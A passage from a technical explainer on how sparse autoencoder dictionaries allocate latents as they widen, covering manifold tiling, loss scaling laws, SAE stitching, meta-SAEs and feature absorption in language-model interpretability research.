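To minimise the loss, training should place each latent where it removes the most error, weighted by how often that error occurs. If one latent is enough for a feature, the best dictionary has one latent for each of the most common features. But if a common feature keeps benefiting from extra latents, the best dictionary can devote most of its width to a few common features and leave out the rare ones. Michaud and colleagues derived the conditions for each outcome in 2025. The evidence leans towards latents spreading out over many features, but nobody has yet measured, in a language model, the two quantities that determine which outcome occurs.

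### The allocation model

Michaud and colleagues adapted a model that Ari Brill had published in 2024 to explain how a neural network's loss falls as the network grows. Number the language model's features 1, 2, 3 and so on from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of tokens on which feature $i$ is active. The SAE has $N$ latents, all of them alive, and $n_i$ of them represent feature $i$. When feature $i$ is active, $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss on it under the best use of those latents. The aim is to choose the $n_i$ that minimise

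$$\mathcal{L}(N) = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

The loss splits into one term per feature under three assumptions:

- Each latent fires only when one particular feature is active.
- The decoder columns of a feature's latents lie inside the subspace that the feature occupies.
- The subspaces of different features are at right angles to each other.

The sparsity penalty is a sum over latents, so it splits into one term per feature if every latent belongs to one feature. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared reconstruction error splits the same way if the features lie in perpendicular subspaces.

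Real dictionaries break these assumptions to some extent. Feature absorption breaks the assumption that each latent belongs to a single feature, and superposition breaks the assumption of right angles, although the overlaps may be small enough for the sum to remain a fair approximation. A more serious problem is that the model describes the best possible allocation, which training may not find. In the artificial-data tests above, SAEs with enough latents for every feature still missed the rare ones.

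### When one latent is enough

Suppose that every feature is a single direction and that one latent captures it completely. The first latent on feature $i$ lowers the loss by $p_i$ (taking all features to be equally large when active), and a second latent on the same feature lowers it by nothing. The best dictionary therefore covers the $N$ most common features, and the remaining loss is the total frequency of the others. If frequencies follow a power law $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ with $\alpha > 0$, then

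$$\mathcal{L}(N) \propto \sum_{i>N} i^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \int_N^\infty x^{-(1+\alpha)}\,dx = \frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ describes how quickly feature frequency falls with rank, and Zipf's law corresponds to $\alpha = 0$. Making a dictionary ten times as wide reduces the loss to 32% of its original value when $\alpha = 0.5$, but only to 79% when $\alpha = 0.1$.

### When a feature can use many latents

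Some features are manifolds. Language models represent the days of the week, for example, as points around a circle. An SAE can represent a circle with a basis of four latents, one for each direction along two axes, and add them together to reach any point. It can also use many latents that each point to a different part of the circle, so that one is enough on any token. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) calls this second arrangement tiling, because localised units cover the range of a variable.

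With tiling, extra latents keep reducing the error. If one latent fires per token and the latents are evenly spaced around the circle, the average squared error is 18% of the total with 4 latents, 5% with 8 and 1.3% with 16.

Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on every feature falls as $L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents assigned to the feature. For a circular feature, the error falls about fourfold each time $n$ doubles, so $\beta$ is about 2 and a modest number of latents removes nearly all of the error. When $\beta$ is small, each extra latent reduces the loss only slightly, but adding latents keeps helping even when $n is already large.

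In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the loss. The gain from one more latent, $\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, must therefore be the same for every feature that has latents. It follows that a feature's share of the latents is proportional to its frequency raised to the power $1/(1+\beta)$. Frequency in turn falls with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so the number of latents on feature $i$ is

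$$n_i = \kappa\, i^{-\gamma} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

where $\kappa$ is the same for every feature and depends on the width. The allocation shrinks down the ranking and reaches one latent at rank $D = \kappa^{1/\gamma}$. The model treats features beyond that rank as undiscovered, so $D$ is the number of features the dictionary discovers. The latents must add up to $N$:

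$$N = \kappa \sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

If $\alpha < \beta$, then $\gamma$ is below 1 and the sum keeps growing, roughly as $D^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. Substituting $\kappa = D^\gamma$ gives

$$D \approx (1-\gamma)\,N = \frac{\beta-\alpha}{1+\beta}\,N$$

The number of discovered features grows in proportion to the dictionary width, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, just as it does when one latent is enough to represent each feature.

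If $\beta < \alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1 and the sum approaches a fixed limit $Z$. That makes $\kappa$ about $N/Z$, and

$$D \approx \left(\frac{N}{Z}\right)^{1/\gamma} \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

The exponent is below 1, so the share of latents that capture new features shrinks towards zero, and most added latents refine manifolds that already have many latents. The loss on undiscovered features falls as $N^{-\alpha(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, which is faster than the $N^{-\beta}$ for discovered features, so the overall loss follows $N^{-\beta}$. Michaud and colleagues call this the pathological regime.

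The table applies these formulas with $\alpha = 0.5$ throughout.

| Latents | Features found, one latent each | Features found, $\beta = 1$ | Features found, $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 260,000 | 7,500 |
| 10 million | 10 million | 2.6 million | 38,000 |
| 100 million | 100 million | 25 million | 190,000 |

In the last column, about a third of all latents go to the most common feature. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, an average of about 33 latents per feature. This can happen without a wide gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the formulas give about 2.8 million features at that width.

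This allocation minimises the loss, so a better optimiser would not correct it. Changing it would require a different loss, or training text in which the rare features are more common.

The problem could also be milder, if most features are single directions and only a few are manifolds. Suppose one manifold is active on 10% of tokens and has $\beta = 0.05$. Its $n$-th latent lowers the loss by about $0.1 \times 0.05 \times n^{-1.05}$. A latent for a single-direction feature that appears once in 10 million tokens lowers it by $10^{-7}$. Adding a latent to the manifold therefore lowers the loss more until the manifold has about 30,000 latents. A hundred such manifolds would take 3 million latents, a quarter of the live latents in Anthropic's widest dictionary.

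### How much extra latents help on one manifold

To estimate $\beta$, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data containing a single manifold. On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss fell gradually, and for the higher-dimensional spheres it was still falling at 10,000 latents. For spheres in six to eight dimensions, the slope between 100 and 10,000 latents gave a $\beta$ of about 0.05, so a hundredfold increase in latents cut the loss by only about 21%.

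The L1 penalty probably explains why the loss kept falling. Sixteen latents are enough to reconstruct any point on a sphere in eight dimensions, but their activations add up to about 2.3 on average when the sphere has radius 1. A latent that points straight at the data point needs an activation of only 1. Each added latent points closer to some data points than the existing latents do, which lowers the penalty slightly.

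Real features also vary in intensity, whereas all points on a hollow sphere have the same intensity. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, enough for one latent in each direction along every basis vector. This held for both ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and JumpReLU SAEs. An eight-dimensional feature would then take about 16 latents however wide the dictionary became, and the number of discovered features would again grow in proportion to the width. Michaud and colleagues call this probably the strongest argument against the pathological regime.

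A likely reason is that a latent with a fixed threshold cannot separate direction from intensity. Intensities in the JumpReLU test ranged from 0.5 to 2, and a latent that fires on a point of intensity 0.5 in exactly its own direction also fires on a point of intensity 2 that is up to 75° away. Such a latent covers far too much of the sphere to be one of thousands of tiles.

The result may not hold for more complicated shapes. Michaud and colleagues were unsure about "ripples", where a manifold has few dimensions of its own but curves through many others. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) have since tested similar shapes in *The Geometric Wall*. They built 150 artificial manifolds with 4 to 16 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. Thirteen were flat sheets, and the rest were sheets bent by random waves. On each manifold, they trained TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ and widths from 256 to 4,096.

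The SAEs reconstructed the flat sheets almost perfectly. On the bent sheets, the error kept falling as width increased, even though 256 latents is already at least eight times as many as a basis for the sheet would need. Among the manifolds with seven or more dimensions, the number of dimensions alone explained 82% of the variance in how fast the error fell, and the amount of bending explained 9%. Bending explained 51% of the variance in the error that remained at 4,096 latents, and dimension explained 23%. Curved features may therefore absorb many more than two latents per dimension. However, each of these SAEs could use all 32 active latents on one manifold, and an SAE on a language model has to share its active latents among all the features present on a token.

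### Looking for crowded latents in real dictionaries

If thousands of latents tile one manifold, some of their decoder directions should be very close together. For example, a hundred latents spaced evenly around a circle are 3.6° apart, so neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.998. Michaud and colleagues found that, in Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, nearest neighbours were more similar than random directions, but very few were nearly identical.

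In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a nearest neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one dictionary of about 262,000 latents. Every neighbour was dead across more than 250 million tokens, so the two latents in a pair were not both tiling a manifold. Many of the live latents fired on single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether training had started to tile a manifold with these pairs and then killed one latent in each to lower L0.

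They found much more crowding in an SAE with 7,680 latents trained on Inception-v1, an image-recognition network. Some of it may be duplication instead of tiling. An L1 penalty is the same whether one latent has an activation of 2 or two identical latents each have an activation of 1, so it does little to discourage copies.

The test is also weak for manifolds with many dimensions, where latents can lie farther apart. If 10,000 latents pointed in random directions in an eight-dimensional subspace, a typical nearest neighbour would be about 20° away, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.94. A dictionary could therefore devote a large share of its latents to such features and have almost none with a nearest-neighbour similarity above 0.97.

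Bhalla and colleagues found direct evidence that real SAEs spread manifolds over many latents. They trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with expansion factors of 8 and 16, and studied concepts such as days, colours, temperatures and years. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. On the years manifold, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade.

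A compact basis like the one Michaud and colleagues saw on artificial data would have levelled off much earlier. Many redundant latents also overlapped on the manifold instead of dividing it neatly, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

Their work weakens the nearest-neighbour test further. They took three latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and tested which similarity measures grouped them correctly. Measures based on which latents fire together did, but similarity between decoder directions did not. Latents can evidently share a manifold without having nearly the same decoder direction.

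Even so, dilution is compatible with either regime. If each manifold took 50 latents at every width, the dictionary would still discover features in proportion to its width. The pathological regime requires the number of latents per manifold to keep growing as the dictionary widens, and Bhalla and colleagues did not test whether it does.

### What tiling would do to firing rates

The allocation model also has a consequence for firing rates, which gives another way to test it. Suppose $n_i$ latents tile feature $i$ and one of them fires each time the feature occurs. Each latent then fires on a share $p_i/n_i$ of tokens on average. Since the best allocation has $n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$, that rate is proportional to

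$$p_i^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$ the exponent is only 0.048, so if one feature is a million times rarer than another, its latents fire about half as often. A dictionary made up mostly of features with this $\beta$ would have nearly uniform firing rates, because the firings of common features would be spread over many more latents.

Real dictionaries differ from this, since their firing rates range over several orders of magnitude. Tiled features with a $\beta$ near 0.05 therefore cannot account for most of a real dictionary, at least if training comes close to the best allocation. A few common manifolds could still have thousands of latents each. Those latents would all fire at similar rates and would be hard to pick out in a histogram of the whole dictionary.

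### Estimating α

Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate $\alpha$ from the slopes of rank-frequency curves in Gemma Scope, which are −0.57 and −0.74 for two of its dictionaries. They write that if latents and features matched one to one, the slopes would imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define $\alpha$ by $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, which makes the slope $-(1+\alpha)$, so the two slopes give an $\alpha$ of −0.43 and −0.26. The published estimate seems to use the slope's magnitude as $\alpha$.

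The discrepancy does not affect the derivation of the two regimes, and Michaud and colleagues present the estimate as speculation, but it does change which regime the estimate suggests. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7 would put dictionaries in the pathological regime unless $\beta$ were at least as large. A negative $\alpha$ is below every possible $\beta$, so the same slopes would favour the regime in which the number of features discovered keeps pace with width. However, the model assumes that $\alpha$ is positive. With a negative $\alpha$, the frequencies would add up to infinity unless the number of features were finite.

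Other evidence gives values in between.

| Source of the estimate | Implied $\alpha$ | Regime if $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope slopes, as published | 0.5 to 0.7 | Pathological |
| Gemma Scope slopes, converted with the model's definition | −0.43 to −0.26 | Discovery keeps pace |
| Power laws that Peter and Søgaard fitted to whole dictionaries | 0 to 0.2 | Either |
| Scaling exponents of language models | 0.07 and 0.34 | Pathological |

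The last row comes from another idea that Michaud and colleagues call highly speculative. If a language model learns its features in order of frequency as it grows, how fast its loss falls with size should reflect how quickly features become rarer. Two well-known measurements of that speed gave 0.07 and 0.34.

None of these figures directly measures feature frequencies. The Gemma Scope slopes leave out the steeper end of the curve, where the rare features would be, and tiling flattens the curve by dividing a common feature's firings among many latents.

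The concept threshold does not settle the matter either. In the model, the frequency of the rarest discovered feature falls as $N^{-(1+\min(\alpha,\beta))}$. The measured threshold falls roughly as $1/N$, so the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ should be near zero. That could mean that features follow Zipf's law, or that common manifolds are absorbing most of the latents.

### How reconstruction loss falls with width

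Reconstruction error gives the most precise measure of how dictionaries improve with width, and researchers have studied it in two ways. In an April 2024 note on scaling laws for dictionary learning, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute, whether or not training had converged. Gao and colleagues did the same on GPT-4 and found that the error follows a power law in compute, except in the smallest SAEs. They also trained SAEs to convergence, which shows how much of the error depends on width alone.

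For SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula in the width $n$ and the number of active latents $k$. Their letters clash with the exponents above, so the formula here uses others:

$$L(n,k) = \exp\left(a + b\ln k + c\ln n + g \ln k \ln n\right) + \exp\left(u + v\ln k\right)$$

| Constant | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $g$ | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −0.50 | 0.26 | −0.017 | −0.042 | −1.32 | −0.085 |

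$L$ is the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation, so a value of 1 means the SAE has learned nothing useful. The term containing $n$ is the reducible loss, which shrinks as the dictionary widens. The other term is the irreducible loss, which depends only on $k$. The formula holds only when $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that number.

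At $k = 32$ the exponent of $n$ is $-0.017 - 0.042 \times \ln 32 \approx -0.163$, and the formula reduces to about $1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$.

| Width | Reducible loss | Irreducible loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Once a dictionary has a million latents, more than half of its remaining error is irreducible, meaning that extra width cannot remove it. Halving the reducible part takes a dictionary about 71 times as wide. Extra width helps more when more latents are active. At $k = 128$, the exponent on width is −0.22, the irreducible loss is 0.18, and halving the reducible part takes a dictionary about 23 times as wide.

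Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error at the same $k$, and that their error falls more slowly with width. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, the remaining error made GPT-4's predictions only about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

### Is the irreducible loss really irreducible?

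The irreducible term is the error that would remain at infinite width, so it has to be extrapolated from a bend in the curve. Gao and colleagues were initially unsure that it should exist, but included it because it substantially improved their fits. They suggest that some of the activations may be unstructured noise. In their tests on pure noise, however, the error still fell slowly with width, as $n^{-0.04}$.

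Zaher and colleagues propose curvature as another source. The active latents on any token span a flat space of at most $k$ dimensions, and a curved manifold bends out of that space. Adding latents provides more flat pieces to choose from, but each piece is still flat. They estimate that a feature of $d$ dimensions can bend in up to $d(d+1)/2$ further directions. The layers they fitted in detail have an estimated 15 to 26 dimensions, so covering those dimensions and every possible bend would take at least 135 active latents.

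To test this on language models, they fitted the scaling law separately at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, too few to estimate an irreducible term. At the three layers of the 2B model with more widths, the estimated exponent depended heavily on whether the formula included that term. The values below are for $k = 50$.

| Formula | Exponent of width at the three layers |
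|---|---|
| With an irreducible term | −0.38 to −0.40 |
| Without one | −0.12 to −0.23 |

In both models, layers with higher estimated curvature and dimension had a higher irreducible loss, although this comparison covers only six layers. Across all layers, curvature was the best single predictor of the exponent fitted without an irreducible term. Zaher and colleagues attribute this mainly to the irreducible loss, because a high irreducible loss flattens the curve.

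They report that their exponents fitted without an irreducible term come within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value at a similar depth. But the GPT-4 value, −0.18 at $k = 50$, comes from a fit that includes the term, so their exponents fitted with it, −0.38 to −0.40, are the closer comparison. By that comparison, loss falls about twice as fast with width in the Gemma dictionaries as in the GPT-4 ones.

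Training length may also contribute to the bend. Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope SAEs that have up to 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens, and those that have about 1 million latents on 16 billion tokens. Zaher and colleagues calculate that the widest would need about 60 billion tokens to be as close to convergence as the narrow ones, if the trend from GPT-4 applied. Undertraining would raise the error of the wide dictionaries, so the curve would level off too early and the irreducible loss would look too large.

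### Why a smooth loss curve does not show which features an SAE learned

In the allocation model, the reducible loss falls as a power of the width, and the exponent is the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The measured exponents are all well above 0.05 in size, which is further evidence that hollow-sphere tiling does not dominate real dictionaries. But an exponent of 0.16 could be $\alpha$, with new latents representing new features, or $\beta$, with new latents refining old ones. The table compares two hypothetical cases in which the loss falls as $N^{-0.16}$.

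| Latents | Features found with $\alpha = 0.16$, $\beta = 1$ | Features found with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.16$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 420,000 | 15,500 |
| 100 million | 42 million | 530,000 |

At 100 million latents, one dictionary has found about 80 times as many features as the other, and their loss curves have the same slope.

The exponent in the GPT-4 fit goes from −0.16 at $k = 32$ to −0.22 at $k = 128$, which suggests that it is not simply $\alpha$. How often features occur depends on the language model and its text, and does not change with the number of latents allowed to fire. Part of the improvement with width must therefore depend on how latents combine to represent features.

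A lower error can also come from having more latents to choose from. Picking 32 latents out of about 1 million conveys at most 522 bits of information about the activation, and picking 32 out of 16.8 million conveys up to 650, not counting how strongly each one fires. Gao and colleagues therefore argue that comparing errors across widths is unfair, and they call training SAEs to the lowest error for a given compute budget "arguably unprincipled". People use a language model for its predictions, so its loss measures what they want, but they train an SAE for its latents, which the error doesn't measure directly.

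Rare features also contribute almost nothing to the total loss. If a concept appears once in 10 million tokens and accounts for 1% of the error a dictionary has to explain on the tokens where it appears, a perfect latent for it lowers the loss by one part in a billion. A million such latents together lower it by 0.001. According to the GPT-4 formula at $k = 32$, widening a dictionary of 16.8 million latents by about 6% has the same effect.

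## What do the added latents represent?

Some latents in a wider dictionary represent information that a narrower one leaves out, and others are finer versions of what the narrower one already has. Both kinds lower the typical firing rate. Based on published figures for one pair of GPT-2 dictionaries, finer versions account for an estimated two-thirds or more, roughly, of the fall in the average rate.

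| Change | What happens | Effect on firing rates | Effect on L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature splitting | Several specific latents replace a general one | One latent's firings are divided among rarer ones | Little or none |
| New information | A latent covers something the narrower dictionary left out | One more latent, which fires as often as that feature occurs | Rises |
| Composition | One latent represents two features that occur together | Latents for combinations fire less often than latents for the parts | Falls |
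| Absorption | A general latent stops firing where a specific one fires | The general latent's rate falls | Falls |

The last column applies to dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. Under TopK, L0 cannot change, so any firings saved go to other latents.

### Splits and newcomers

In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three in its place, according to the blog post *Towards Efficient Feature-Splitting*. One fired on letters in base64 text, one on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The researchers identified the last one by decoding the strings it fired on, which produced readable text, usually snippets of code.

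The split between letters and digits affects the language model's predictions. After a digit token, the next token is unlikely to be another digit, because the tokenizer would have joined the two. The digit latent therefore lowers the predicted probability of digits, and the letter latent does not. If the three latents divided the original latent's tokens without overlapping, they would fire on average a third as often as the original, and L0 would stay the same.

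Templeton and colleagues give an example from much wider dictionaries. A single San Francisco latent in the dictionary with 1 million latents became two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. This family grew at about the same pace as the number of live latents, which also increased about 11-fold over this range. This is only one example, and the researchers chose it to illustrate splitting.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" also reports a group of latents about earthquakes near the Golden Gate Bridge latent in the two wider dictionaries. The 1-million dictionary had no counterpart, and its nearest latents seemed unrelated. Rarity alone may not explain why the earthquake latents are missing, because "earthquake" probably appears more often than one token in a million, the approximate frequency a concept needs to get a latent at that width.

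### Moving latents from a wide dictionary to a narrow one

Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues developed a systematic way to separate new information from finer versions, which they call SAE stitching. They describe it in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with an L1 penalty, with widths from 768 to 98,304. To compare two of them, they did the following:

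1. For each latent in the wider SAE, find the latent in the narrower SAE whose decoder direction is most similar, and record the cosine similarity.
2. Add the wider SAE's latent to the narrower SAE on its own, and measure how the reconstruction error changes.
3. Choose a similarity threshold that roughly separates the latents that lower the error from those that raise it.

A latent that lowers the error supplies information that the narrower SAE lacked. One that raises it usually repeats information already in the reconstruction. Leask and colleagues call latents below the threshold novel latents and those above it reconstruction latents. For GPT-2 small, they set the threshold at 0.7.

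*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier write-up by Bussmann and Leask, gives the counts for the 1,536 latents of one SAE when they are added to the SAE with 768 latents.

| Effect of adding the latent | Novel (similarity up to 0.7) | Reconstruction (similarity above 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 |

The threshold works well for novel latents, since 96% of them lower the narrower SAE's error when added. It is less reliable for reconstruction latents, because a third of them also lower the error. Many latents that resemble an old one therefore carry some new information. Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the error by almost 10%.

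One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the narrower SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, fires on words like "suggest" and "report". On tokens where the "make sure" latent fires, the narrower SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the wider SAE's error is 0.29 higher. This suggests the narrower SAE was missing the phrase, rather than representing it with a combination of other latents.

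Reconstruction latents can't simply be added, so the researchers swapped them in. They linked every pair of latents, one from each SAE, whose similarity was above 0.7, then replaced each linked group from the narrower SAE with its counterpart from the wider one. The swaps almost always lowered L0, and most raised the error slightly. By adding the novel latents and then making all the swaps, the researchers could move gradually from one SAE to the other.

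L0 is the net result of these two changes. It rose from 35.2 at 768 latents to 43.8 at 6,144, then stayed between 42 and 44 up to 98,304. In the wider SAEs, novel latents therefore added about as many firings as finer latents removed. The average firing rate fell 103-fold over the full 128-fold increase in width.

### How many latents are novel at each width

Of the 1,536 latents, 43% were novel. Bussmann and Leask report about 35% across their comparisons, and the same group later reported that one-third are novel when the width doubles. These are shares of all latents in the wider dictionary. If the dictionary kept all its latents when it doubled and every added latent represented something new, the novel share would be 50%. A share of one-third means that about two-thirds of the added latents represent new information, provided that every old latent has a counterpart in the wider dictionary.

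Another set of figures allows an estimate at larger widths. Bussmann and Leask built combined dictionaries by starting with the 768-latent SAE and going through the wider ones in order, adding the latents whose similarity to everything already collected was below 0.7. They left the encoder directions unchanged, so each latent fired on the same tokens as before. The sizes and L0s of the combined dictionaries therefore show how many novel latents they added and how often those latents fired.

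| Widths of the SAEs added | Novel latents | Share of those SAEs' latents | Share of those SAEs' firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 657 of 1,536 | 43% | 45% |
| 3,072; 6,144; 12,288 | 9,060 of 21,504 | 42% | 44% |
| 24,576; 49,152 | about 29,700 of 73,728 | 40% | not known |

The share of latents that are novel hardly changes with width, at least up to about 49,000 latents. Novel latents also fire about as often as the others. If they mostly represented concepts too rare for a narrower dictionary, they should fire much less often.

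The exact shares depend on the threshold. When Leask and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, a threshold of 0.4 separated the two groups best. Some latents may also look novel by chance. Only 94% of latents had a close match between two GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, so about 6% would look novel without any increase in width. In the Llama 3 8B comparison described earlier, with 131,000 latents per SAE, training runs shared only 30% of their latents. A stitching experiment at that scale would also need to compare SAEs of the same size to show how much of the novelty came from the added width.

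### Latents made of smaller parts

Some reconstruction latents were each similar to several latents in the narrower SAE. Ordinary splitting would not produce this, because it divides one latent into several. Leask and colleagues interpret these latents as compositions, each representing a combination of features that the narrower SAE represents separately.

They illustrate the incentive with an example in which every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. The colours are equally common, as are the shapes, and colour is independent of shape.

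| Dictionary | Latents | Firing rate of each | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per colour and per shape | 6 | 1 in 3 | 2 |
| One latent per combination | 9 | 1 in 9 | 1 |

The dictionary with nine latents represents nothing that the smaller one misses. It is only 1.5 times as wide, but each of its latents fires a third as often. With 30 colours and 30 shapes, a dictionary would need 900 latents to represent every combination, instead of 60 to represent each colour and shape separately, so it has to be wide before it can include many combinations.

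To look for compositions in real dictionaries, the team trained an SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents. About four were active per decoder direction, so the average meta-latent was active on about 85 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

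To check whether these breakdowns were meaningful, the team gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 randomly sampled latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the team replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

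Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a wide enough dictionary might find the model's true features, in which case the latents of a narrow dictionary are averages of several of them. Another explanation of splitting is that the true features are fewer and more basic, and that training for sparsity produces combinations of them. The meta-SAE results favour this second explanation but don't settle the question. The meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a large part of each latent was not made of shared parts. Two latents' decoder directions can also share a component that the language model never uses separately.

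Splitting can also divide a manifold, such as the days of the week. In the comments on their post, Bussmann and Leask report that a weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE split into latents for individual days, and some for several days, in the 49,152-latent SAE. The original latent's direction was close to the average of the individual days' directions. If each day were equally common and had one latent, each day's latent would fire a seventh as often as the original.

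### Absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied feature absorption using the first letter of a word, a concept with an unambiguous correct answer. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to give the first letters of words and recorded its activations on those words. They trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) for each letter on these activations and compared the probes with the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs.

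In an SAE with 16,384 latents, one latent responded to words that start with S, with an $F_1$ score of 0.81. It did not fire on the word "short", even though a probe correctly classified the word as starting with S and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. This latent's decoder direction had a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the general latent's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about the same amount in that direction. After this component was removed from the "short" latent, turning the latent off no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer.

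Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose a parent feature and a child feature have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the child only occurs together with the parent. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of tokens with both features and $p_{10}$ the share with only the parent. With one latent for each feature, both fire when both features are present, and the expected L1 penalty (leaving out the coefficient $\lambda$) is

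$$2p_{11} + p_{10}$$

With full absorption, the parent's latent does not fire when the child is present, and the child's latent points in the direction of the two features' sum. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty is only

$$p_{11} + p_{10}$$

Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as absorption goes from none to full. Their proof allows the child's decoder column to be longer than 1. If every column has length 1, full absorption lowers the penalty by $0.59\,p_{11}$ instead of $p_{11}$, as in the earlier example of two latents at right angles. TopK has no such penalty, but absorption still frees a place among the $k$ active latents.

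To measure the absorption rate, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fired. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

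The absorption rate was higher for SAEs with 65,000 latents than for those with 16,000, and higher when L0 was lower. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of open-source ones. They think their measure underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent still fires weakly. It also does not work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token. Papers still use the measure, including *Tree SAE* (2026).

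### A parent that fires on one token in 1,000

Suppose a general fruit latent should fire on one token in 1,000, and a wider dictionary adds latents for three particular fruits that together make up 40% of fruit mentions. The table shows how absorption changes the firing rates, in firings per million tokens.

| Latent | Without absorption | With full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit in general | 1,000 | 600 |
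| Banana | 200 | 200 |
| Lemon | 100 | 100 |
| Cherry | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Contribution to L0 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 |

Absorption lowers the average rate of these four latents from 350 to 250 per million, entirely because the general latent fires less. The median stays at 150 because the specific latents' rates don't change. Across a whole dictionary, absorption should therefore mostly reduce the rates of common and moderately common latents. A thousand such families would free an average of 0.4 active latents per token, which a TopK dictionary can use for something else.

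As the dictionary widens, more kinds of fruit get their own latent and the general latent fires less. Suppose there are 100 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and a kind gets a latent if its frequency is above 1 divided by the number of live latents. Templeton and colleagues measured that threshold only in dictionaries with at least a million live latents, so this is a rough illustration.

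| Live latents | Kinds of fruit with a latent | General latent's firings per million tokens, with full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3 | 647 |
| 65,536 | 12 | 402 |
| 262,144 | 50 | 133 |

Without absorption, the general latent would fire 1,000 times per million tokens at all three widths. With absorption, it comes to represent only the fruits too rare to have their own latents. In the widest dictionary, it no longer fires in most of the cases it once did, but someone comparing firing rates between the narrowest and widest dictionaries might think a rarer concept had appeared.

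### Narrow dictionaries merge features

Making the dictionary narrower reduces absorption but causes another problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging. *Feature Hedging* shows that when an SAE has too few latents for all the features, a latent for one feature also picks up part of the direction of correlated features. Hedging results from the reconstruction loss, unlike absorption, which results from the sparsity penalty.

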